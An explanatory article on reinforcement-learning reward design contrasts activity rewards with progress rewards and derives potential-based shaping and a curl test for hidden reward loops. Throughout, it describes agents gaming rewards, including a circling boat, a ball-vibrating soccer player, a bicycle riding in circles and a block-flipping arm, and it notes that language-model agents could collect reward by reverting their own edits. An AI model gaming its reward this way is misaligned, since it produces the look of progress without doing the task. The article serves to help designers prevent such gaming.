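# Paying for Activity or Paying for Progress: Reward Design for Robots, Simulated Bodies and Language-Model Agents

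## What a reward can pay for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. Researchers call the program, or the robot it controls, an agent. The score is made up of rewards, which are single numbers that a formula written by the designer produces after each action. Engineers have used the method to train walking robots, simulated racing cars and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In each case, the designer has to decide what the formula rewards. It can reward activity, such as moving fast or calling a tool, or progress towards completing the task. The two often give similar results when an agent heads straight for its goal, but they differ when it turns back, because it can still earn rewards for activity while losing progress.

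### A robot and a door

A small robot stands in a straight corridor, with a wall behind it and a door 20 metres ahead. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here that is just its position, though for a heavier machine it would also include speed. Once a second the robot takes an *action*, which is to move a metre forward, move a metre back or stay put. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. An *episode* is one run, from the starting point until the robot reaches the door or time runs out.

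Suppose the reward is 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for every other step. Training does not aim at the next reward taken by itself. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that rolls straight to the door receives its reward of 1 on the twentieth step, so its return is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. A robot that takes 40 steps gets about 0.68. Discounting therefore favours the faster robot, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed. With γ = 1 both robots would get 1, and a designer who wanted speed would have to add something, such as a penalty for every step.

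Reward designers can overlook the fact that rewards add up. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it was compared with the others, but the learning algorithm summed those scores over the whole episode. For example, a designer might reward the agent for not being thirsty because it can't eat while thirsty. If being hungry and not thirsty gets at least as much reward as either of the situations in which the agent has eaten, the best policy is to walk to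 the water and keep drinking until time runs out.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward for reaching the door is *sparse*. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions (a state, an action, and the state that follows) that pay more than the base reward, which is usually zero. A reward is sparse when its density is above zero but far below one. The corridor has 20 positions short of the door with three actions in each, which makes 60 transitions. Only one of them pays, so the density is about 0.017. A *dense* reward pays something on most steps.

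Sparse rewards, such as a point for reaching a door, usually match what the designer wants, but they can be hard to learn from. A robot that starts out rolling about at random may never reach the door, so every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, for video models that solve puzzles, a 0-or-1 reward was enough on mazes, where the model already had a decent success rate before training. On Sokoban (a game of pushing boxes into place) and FlowFree (joining coloured dots with lines), where the success rate began near zero, the same reward gave little useful signal. Partial credit for intermediate features of a solution gives such a model something to learn from before it has solved any puzzles.

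This is why designers add intermediate rewards, a practice usually called reward shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it as giving the agent some rewards on the way to solving a task, instead of rewarding only the final outcome. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives a typical pair of alternatives for a four-legged robot: a reward of 1 for being more than 5 units along a chosen axis and 0 otherwise, or a reward proportional to how far it has moved along that axis. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

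Dense rewards are not always necessary, though. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned faster with a dense reward that depended on the direction and size of each move, but it ended up equally good with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the target.

Reward density alone also doesn't show how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and blocked up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density slightly, but an agent exploring at random found the exit less often. In another experiment, a team of agents had to cross laser beams to reach the exits. Adding a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam made the team learn a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by a few steps made the result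 worse, and longer delays made it worse still, although the density hadn't changed. It therefore matters a good deal which event a reward follows and how closely, so a designer who decides to give rewards along the way still has to choose what to reward.

### Activity and progress

If the robot rolls 10 metres towards the door and then 10 metres back, its *path length* (the total distance travelled) is 20 metres, and its *displacement* (the straight-line distance from start to finish) is 0.

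An *activity reward* pays for doing something, whether or not the task is nearer completion afterwards. At 1 per metre travelled, the robot earns 20 for this outing. A *progress reward* pays for the net change in some measure of task completion, and it is negative when progress is undone. If the measure is the distance d to the door, the reward for one step is

r = d(before the step) − d(after the step)

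and the robot earns 10 on the way out and loses 10 on the way back. Over any walk the intermediate distances cancel, and what remains is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end.

The designer wanted the robot to walk 20 metres straight to the door. Both rewards give 20 for this walk, but the activity reward also gave 20 for going out and coming home. Under the activity reward, if the episode is long enough, the robot can collect more by shuttling back and forth than by reaching the door, which makes the shuttle a positive reward cycle.

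The progress reward cancels exactly over a round trip only when later rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gains on the way out count slightly more than the losses on the way back because they come earlier, so the robot ends with a total of about 0.9. Under the activity reward, with the same discount, it ends with about 18. Potential-based shaping is a version of the progress reward that accounts for the discount.

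Speed and velocity differ in the same way as path length and displacement. Speed is never negative, so the robot's speed is 1 metre per second both going out and coming back. Velocity along a chosen direction has a sign, so it is +1 going out and −1 coming back. Gymnasium's *Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot from a library of training environments, is rewarded for its velocity along the x-axis. On each step of 0.05 seconds, the reward is the change in the robot's x-coordinate divided by 0.05. Over an episode at the default settings, this adds up to 20 times the net displacement along x, whatever route the robot took. Going ten metres out and back therefore adds 200 and then subtracts it, for a total of zero, whereas a reward for speed would total 400.

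The sign of the velocity separates progress from activity only if "forward" is a fixed direction in the world. If the designer instead defines "forward" as the direction the robot is facing, a robot that turns round at the halfway point and comes back head first has a forward velocity of +1 both ways. The reward is then an activity reward, even though its name hasn't changed.

The name of a reward term is generally a poor guide to what it rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) finds that in self-driving cars, the term designers call progress is often the distance travelled or the velocity in the current time step. It points out that a car can collect this reward while driving away from its destination. Displacement can mislead too. A robot 10 metres from its start in the wrong direction has a displacement of 10 metres but has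 made no progress. When the route to the goal bends, the right measure is the distance left along the route. It is safer to ignore the label and check what reward the term gives when the agent undoes what it has just done.

Some rewards belong to neither group. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a well-known example of the activity problem. A robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it cleans up can do best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The book's remedy is to award a point for each clean square at each time step. This rewards a lasting condition rather than a change, so it is not a progress reward in the sense used here. (A progress reward would give a point when a square becomes clean and take one away when it becomes dirty.) It still removes the incentive to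 dump dirt, because the robot earns fewer points while there is dirt on the floor.

A reward for progress and a reward for a condition can have very similar formulas. In one task in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, a robot arm pushes a block to a target, with a dense reward of d₀ − d, where d is the block's distance from the target. If d₀ is the distance at the start, this is the progress made so far. But when it is given at every step, it rewards a condition, because an arm that does nothing still receives reward while the block lies halfway to the target.

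The table shows the rewards that some common reward terms give for the robot's two walks. Both walks take 20 steps and cover 20 metres. The speed, velocity and distance terms give a reward of 1 per metre. The checkpoint is a line on the floor 5 metres from the start.

| Reward term | 20 m to the door | 10 m out, 10 m back | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 20 | 20 | Activity |
| Signed velocity along the corridor | 20 | 0 | Progress, while that direction leads to the goal |
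| Energy use, charged at 0.1 per metre | −2 | −2 | Activity, with a minus sign |
| Staying upright, 1 per step | 20 | 20 | Neither: pays for a condition |
| Change in distance to the door | 20 | 0 | Progress |
| Checkpoint, 1 for every crossing | 1 | 2 | Activity |
| Checkpoint, first crossing only | 1 | 1 | Neither, strictly: a part payment that retreat does not cancel |
| Success, 1 at the door | 1 | 0 | Neither: pays for the outcome |

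If a checkpoint reward counts every crossing, a robot that crosses and returns to the start receives twice as much as one that continues to the goal. Rewarding only the first crossing limits the total, but the robot keeps the reward even if it then retreats. The energy penalty depends on activity as much as the speed reward does, but a robot cannot accumulate reward from it by going in circles, because each circle adds to the penalty. However, the penalty can make standing still attractive.

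A progress reward also depends on how well its measure captures the task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face. A reward for the change in height would have rewarded the same flip.

### Language models as agents

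A language-model agent fits this scheme with a few substitutions. It works through a task in *turns*. In each turn it acts, usually by calling a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reads the result. The model is the policy, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The true state (every file, web page and database the task touches) is mostly hidden from the model, so the history of messages and tool results stands in for it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines the policy as a choice of action given all observations and actions so far. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides actions into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and tool calls, which fetch information or change something. It contrasts this with earlier reinforcement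 learning on language models, where an episode was one prompt, one answer and one score, and the model could not return to an earlier state. Its reward formula for agents gives one reward for completing the task, another for "step-level progress", and zero otherwise. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses only the first, an *outcome reward* at the end of the episode. What should earn the second reward is much less settled. A designer could reward newly passed software tests, but the formula would also allow a fixed reward for every tool call. If an agent edits a file and then reverses the edit, the file is unchanged but the history is two turns longer. The agent is rewarded for both turns if the reward counts turns, but receives a total of zero if the reward is based on the change in the file's contents.

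## How a reward comes to pay for going in circles

The reversed file edit and the robot's walk out and back both end where they began. A designer can check a reward formula for this problem before training by adding up the rewards along any sequence of actions that returns the agent to the state where the sequence started. If the sum is positive, the sequence is a *positive reward cycle*. The agent can repeat it for more reward until the episode ends, but it can collect the reward for finishing only once.

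A positive cycle doesn't always make looping the best policy, because finishing may still be worth more. If one round takes L steps and has a discounted total of C, then repeating it for ever is worth

C + γᴸC + γ²ᴸC + … = C / (1 − γᴸ)

and looping is better when this exceeds the return from finishing.

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a stricter version of the test. They train models to work through series of images with software tools, and they measure progress on a task as a number between 0 and 1. They call a reward loop-neutral if it adds up to exactly zero over every sequence of progress values that ends where it began. Because this version depends only on the measure of progress, it also works for a language-model agent, whose history of messages never returns to an earlier state. They prove that a reward passes the test only if it equals the change in some score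 of progress, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping. A designer doesn't need the sum to be exactly zero, because a fixed penalty for every step fails the test but still makes each round trip lose reward.

### Four ways a loop comes to pay

A reward formula can create positive cycles in four main ways. It may reward a magnitude, reward the same event repeatedly, reward the agent at each step for how good the current state is, or reward gains without penalizing losses.

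Speed and distance travelled don't depend on direction, so a robot rewarded for either one collects reward in proportion to the length of its route, even if it ends where it started, as it did when it walked out and back. An energy penalty removes the incentive to go in circles only if it is larger than the reward. A robot that receives 1 per metre and loses 0.1 per metre for energy still gains 0.9 for every metre of a circle.

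A formula can also reward the same useful event repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which set out the theory of reward shaping, traces some well-known "bugs" to badly designed shaping rewards. One involves a robot soccer player and is outlined in Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024). The natural reward is for scoring goals, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The player then "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. The first touch brings a goal nearer, but later touches earn the same reward without changing anything in the match. If a touch earned 1 point and a goal earned 100, a player touching the ball twice a second would earn as much as a goal every 50 seconds. The reward for the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner has the same fault, as does the one for the racing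 boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which circled to hit targets that kept reappearing.

Designers can limit this by rewarding each event only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through street-level panoramas, and in some experiments it gave early rewards within 200 metres of the goal. These rewards rose from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived. A single reward at 150 metres was worth half the goal reward, so an agent wandering there could soon have earned more than by arriving. To prevent this, the designers rewarded each panorama only once, and only when the agent was getting closer to the goal. A longer route past more panoramas could still earn slightly more than a short one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward formulas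 written by language models, likewise explains that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers, whereas a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs and late finishes.

Rewarding a robot at each step for the state it is in causes a different problem, because the cycle can be a single step long. Suppose the robot in the corridor receives, every second, a reward equal to the fraction of the corridor it has covered. One metre short of the door, it receives 0.95 per second. Stepping through the door earns 1 and ends the episode. With two or more seconds left, the robot earns more (ignoring discounting) by standing still in front of the door. Finishing would be the better choice if the episode continued after arrival and the robot kept receiving 1 per second, so the fault lies in combining a per-step reward for the current state with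 an ending that stops the rewards. Parr's slides describe a bicycle with this fault. It earns a bonus for balancing, and it may ride in circles for ever because turning towards the goal risks a fall.

Chen and colleagues compare this kind of reward with a reward for progress, in theory and in an experiment. In their proof, one agent quickly completes every subgoal except the final answer and then holds back, while another advances steadily and finishes on the last action. With five equal subgoals and 32 actions, a reward for the current level gives 25.6 to the agent that holds back and 16.5 to the one that finishes, and the gap widens as the number of actions grows. The comparison is a little unfair because one agent is faster than the other, but it shows that summing this reward over all actions can rank failure above success.

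The effect in training was much milder. Chen and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 tasks. The model fully completed 25.8% of them when rewarded for changes in progress, 22.6% when rewarded for its level of progress at every step, and 23.8% with no progress reward. The gap was probably small partly because their training method weights each action by its immediate reward, compared with other actions at a similar stage, and does not add up later rewards. The extra reward from lingering for many steps therefore has little effect on how actions are weighted.

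### The bicycle

Rewarding gains without penalizing losses is the easiest of these mistakes to make, because the agent is still rewarded for moving towards the goal. The classic case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal.

Randløv described the balancing stage in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the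 longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, the point at which training stopped.

If the only reward signal is a penalty for falling, the agent can't earn reward by riding in circles, because an upright bicycle earns zero wherever it goes. But the agent also has no reason to go anywhere in particular. For the second task, with the goal a kilometre away, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm observe that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) slide presentation *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

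Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. With the goal a kilometre off, a circle of radius 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it about 40 metres further away on the other. The agent earns about 40 points for a lap of 126 metres. A circle of radius 50 metres earns about 100 points for a lap of 314 metres, which is the same rate of about a third of a point per metre ridden. Riding straight to the goal earns a full point per metre, but the reward stops after a kilometre. By circling, the agent earns as much after a little over three kilometres and can keep earning.

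A recent experiment isolates the same mistake. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid, 9 squares by 9, through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. An agent that reached the goal received between 0.1 and 1, depending on its speed. Some agents also received a bonus whenever they moved closer to the goal in a straight line, with no charge for moving away. Around any closed route the gains and losses in distance are equal, so this bonus pays half of all the movement to and fro:

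bonus for one round = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the distance measure)

None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. Without any bonus, all ten runs learned to get through the wall and nine out of ten learned to cross the lava.

Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. The smallest loop, between two neighbouring squares, takes six actions because the agent has to turn round at each end. It earns about 0.118 per round, so repeating it for ever at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. Reaching the goal directly is worth at most about 1 from the task and 1 from the bonus, before discounting. The agents also found better loops, which collected 11.0 to 11.5 in a 324-step episode, while the smallest loop would collect about 6.4.

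### When the loop is worth more than the goal

Klassen's slides give an example small enough to solve by hand, with four squares in a row and the goal beyond the last one. The final move into the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other move, left or right, earns −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between squares, which raises the reward for those moves to 2. A move to the left still earns −1.

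One step right and one step left therefore earn a total reward of 1, so the chain has a positive reward cycle. With a bonus of less than 2, the penalties for the two steps would make the round trip's total reward negative.

For an agent starting on the leftmost square, going straight to the goal is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³, and moving back and forth forever between the first two squares is worth (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²). The table compares the two for several discount factors. Its second column gives 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter much.

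| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Straight to the goal | Shuttling for ever | Goal reward needed to beat the best loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 103.0 | 50.8 | 49 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 104.5 | 100.8 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 105.7 | 500.8 | 499 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 106.0 | 5,000.8 | 4,999 |

The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.9952, an effective horizon of about 208 steps. The agent does better to shuttle than to finish only when γ is higher than this.

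The choice is easiest to see on the last square, next to the goal. Stepping left and back once more earns 2γ − 1, but it delays the 100 by two steps, which reduces its value by 100(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 the detour earns 0.98 and the delay loses 1.99, so the agent should finish. At γ = 0.999 the detour earns 0.998 and the delay loses only 0.20, so the agent should turn back. It faces the same choice when it returns, so it should turn back every time. This loop is slightly better than the one at the far end because the agent collects two more bonuses on its way to the last square. It therefore becomes better than finishing at a slightly lower discount factor, γ ≈ 0.9950.

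Whether the flaw shows therefore depends on the length of the horizon. A designer might test this reward at γ = 0.99 and see agents head for the goal. If the designer later raises γ to 0.999 so that the agent can take on longer tasks, the best policy becomes shuttling. Time limits have a similar effect. Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns 106, and shuttling earns more once the episode is longer than 212 steps.

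With a short horizon, discounting can make endless small costs add up to less than a few larger costs that come soon. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on positions 0 to 5 that must reach position 5 at the lowest cost. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the trip from 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that endless series adds up to only 10, while the discounted cost of the trip is 11.4. The best policy is then to stay at the wall, and this remains true up to a discount factor of about 0.916. The test for positive cycles doesn't detect this problem, because no cycle here earns anything.

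### Why training often ends in the loop

Even when finishing is the better policy, an agent may not learn to finish, because it usually finds the loop's rewards long before the goal's. In the 20-metre corridor, a robot that steps forward or back at random needs about 400 steps on average to reach the door, but its first step forward earns a bonus for getting closer.

The way common training algorithms assign credit adds to the problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used one of them, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which evaluates an action partly by the rewards that follow it. With their settings, the weight on those rewards shrinks by about 6% per step, so most of the direct evidence comes from about the next 17 steps. For anything later, PPO uses a learned estimate of future reward, which can't reflect the goal until the agent has reached it. Meanwhile, training makes the looping actions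 more likely, so the agent tries other actions less often. This may have contributed to their 20 failures as much as the loop's high return did.

Raising the reward for finishing can stop an agent from circling. In the four-square chain this works at any fixed discount factor, but the reward must be about half the effective horizon (last column of the table). A reward of 100 is enough at γ = 0.995, while about 5,000 is needed at γ = 0.9999. If the episode has a time limit and no discounting, no amount is enough, because an agent that can tell how much time is left does best to shuttle until the last few moves and then walk into the goal, collecting both the bonuses and the final reward. A larger final reward also doesn't help an agent that has never reached the goal during training.

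Raising the reward can also cause a new problem. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a robot that goes back to the start each time it reaches the goal and tries to keep its average cost per step low. They show that the originally best route stays best only if the bonus for arriving is within a certain range. If the bonus is too small, the robot does better by repeating a low-cost loop away from the goal. If it is too large, the robot may switch to a route with fewer steps but a higher total cost, because it can then collect the bonus more often.

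Changing the reward for the loop itself is more reliable. In the chain, potential-based shaping without discounting adds 3 for each move right and subtracts 3 for each move left. These cancel over a round trip, so the agent again loses 2 per trip, regardless of the episode's length or the size of the final reward.

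## Potential-based shaping and why its loops cancel

With discounting, a plain progress reward leaves a small remainder over a round trip: about 0.9 for the corridor robot's walk out and back at γ = 0.99. Ng and colleagues proposed a form of progress reward that leaves no such remainder. The designer chooses a *potential*, written Φ (phi), which is a function that gives each state a number. Usually the number is an estimate of how far the task has advanced. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′, it receives a shaping reward on top of the task's own reward:

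F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward is the change in potential, except that the discount factor multiplies the new state's potential. Suppose the potential Φ is the robot's distance in metres from its starting point, and the discount factor is 0.99. Rolling from metre 5 to metre 6 then gives a reward of 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94, and rolling back gives 0.99 × 5 − 6 = −1.05. The penalty for going back is larger than the reward for going forward, but it comes later and is therefore discounted more. Over a full trip out and back to the starting point, these two effects cancel exactly, and the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.

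### What is left of the sum

The same thing happens on any route. To add up the shaping rewards of an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, multiply each step's reward by the discount for that step:

Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the line below it. After T steps only two terms survive:

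γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

This is a telescoping sum, so the total depends only on the first state, the final state and, through γᵀ, the length of the episode. The agent cannot influence the first state. The term containing γᵀ shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode does end, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Under these conditions, which real training set-ups do not always meet, every policy collects the same total from shaping, −Φ(first state).

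For a loop of L steps that starts and ends in a state s, the formula gives (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). With discounting, this is zero only if Φ(s) is zero, and it is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Negative potentials are common because many designers use minus the distance to the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warns against saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. However, looping cannot raise the agent's total shaping reward above what other behaviour would earn. For example, standing still in s for L steps earns the same amount as the loop.

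In the grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, repeating the smallest loop forever gave a total of about 2.0 with the one-sided bonus. Potential-based shaping with a potential of −1 at the start gives about 0.06 for a six-action loop from there. Repeating that loop forever gives a total of 1, the same shaping reward an agent receives for walking straight to the goal. The loop therefore has no advantage from shaping, and the reward for reaching the goal determines which behaviour is better.

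### Why the best policy stays the same

Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best. Klassen gives another proof in his slides that uses the value of each action, and so also shows how shaping changes the values a learning algorithm estimates.

The *action value* Q\*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest value. The *Bellman equation* connects the values in one state with those in the next:

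Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task's own reward for the step, max selects the best action a′ in the next state, and E averages over the possible next states if the outcome is random. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action that can follow it.

The proof begins by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s)

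Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the max, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The two potentials in the middle are the shaping reward F. The expression Q\* − Φ now appears on the left for the current state and on the right for the next one. Call it Q̂:

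Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, in which the agent receives R + F. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must give the optimal action values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of the actions, and so the best action, unchanged.

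Shaping shifts the values of all policies, including bad ones, by −Φ(s). A policy that falls 1 point short of the best possible return with shaping also falls 1 point short without it. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Potential-based shaping also works when several agents learn together. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives each player its own potential and proves that the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

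### The four squares again

On the four-square chain, Klassen replaces the flat bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, each move right between squares then gives a reward of 2 and each move left gives −4, so moving back and forth gives a total of −2 per round trip.

The table lists the optimal action values, assuming no discounting and zero potential at the goal. The move into the goal then gives a reward of 100 − 9 = 91.

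| Square | Φ | Right, unshaped | Left, unshaped | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 97 | – | 97 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| 3 | 6 | 99 | 97 | 93 | 91 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 89 |

In every row the shaped values are lower than the unshaped ones by Φ, and wherever the agent has a choice, moving right is better than moving left by 2 points. (Klassen's drawing gives the goal a potential of 9 instead, so that the last move still pays 100. Without discounting, this adds 9 to every run that reaches the goal and makes no difference to the choice.)

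With potential-based shaping, a longer horizon no longer makes shuttling better than going to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the shaping rewards for shuttling endlessly between the first two squares cancel and the penalty of 1 per move remains, so the return is −1,000. Going straight to the goal returns about 97. Raising γ further lowers the return from shuttling.

### Rewards that are not potentials

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no potential Φ can produce a given shaping reward, then for some choice of *dynamics* (the rules by which actions lead to next states) and of the task's own reward, adding the shaping reward makes the agent's best policy wrong for the task.

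Shaping can be useful without being potential-based, although Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the theorem to mean otherwise. The flat bonus on the chain doesn't come from a potential, yet at γ = 0.99 the best policy is still to go straight to the goal. But the designer has no guarantee that the bonus will work on other tasks, and it fails on the same chain at γ = 0.999.

A small example illustrates the idea behind the converse. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from one state to another, and the shaping reward adds up to 5 along the upper route and 3 along the lower. One can then build a task in which the agent must choose between these routes and the task's own reward is 1 point higher on the lower one. The lower route is better by 1 without shaping, but the upper route is better by 1 with it. To be safe in every task, a shaping reward must therefore give equal totals along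 all such pairs of routes, the property that ties it to a potential.

The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. That is a strange assumption for a robot in a building, which can't jump between distant rooms. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the converse still holds when the designer can rule out some transitions in advance. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions, dynamics and rewards.) The result requires that whenever two different states might follow the current one, different actions could lead to them. For a designer who knows that the world is a grid, but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only reward that is safe to add.

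If the dynamics are fixed and known, other changes to the reward can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. This is mostly of theoretical interest to a designer, because people use reinforcement learning largely on tasks whose dynamics they can't write down.

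### A test for hidden loops

Jenner and colleagues reached their result through an analogy with physics. Carrying a weight up a hill and back to the same spot leaves its gravitational energy unchanged, whatever the route, because that energy depends only on height. Physicists call a force with this property conservative and write it as the gradient (roughly, the slope) of a potential.

In the reinforcement-learning version, states are points and possible transitions are arrows between them. The gradient of Φ along an arrow from s to s′ is the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The discounted sum of rewards along a path corresponds to the work done by a force. Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

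A designer can't compare all endless paths, but physics has a local test, the *curl*, which measures how strongly a field drives things round in small circles. Jenner and colleagues define a counterpart on diamonds, their name for pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. The curl of a diamond is the discounted reward along one path minus the discounted reward along the other. If a reward comes from a potential, the curl of every diamond is zero.

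In the corridor, the robot can stand still for two seconds or roll a metre forward and a metre back. These two paths form a diamond because they start and end in the same place. The table gives the totals for a robot 5 metres from its start, at γ = 0.99.

| Reward | Stand still twice | Forward, then back | Curl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per metre travelled | 0 | 1.99 | −1.99 |
| 1 per metre closer to the door, no charge for retreat | 0 | 1 | −1 |
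| Plain change in distance to the door | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ the metres from the start | −0.0995 | −0.0995 | 0 |

The test detects the activity reward, the mistake in the bicycle's reward, and the small remainder that discounting leaves in a plain progress reward. The size of the curl shows how much more the robot gains from one pointless excursion than from standing still.

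Zero curl everywhere proves that a potential exists only if the task has enough diamonds, meaning that any two steps out of the same state can each be followed by one more step that brings the paths back together. The corridor meets this condition. A task with irreversible choices may not, because two branches that never rejoin form no diamond, and a reward could then favour one branch even though the curl is zero everywhere. Where the condition holds, the proof fills the area between two long paths with diamonds and shows that the diamonds' discounted curls add up to the difference between the paths' returns, so the returns are equal if every curl is zero.

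### Choosing a potential

The invariance theorem holds whether or not the potential Φ is useful, so a designer could assign random numbers to the states without changing the best policy. Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on which Φ the designer picks.

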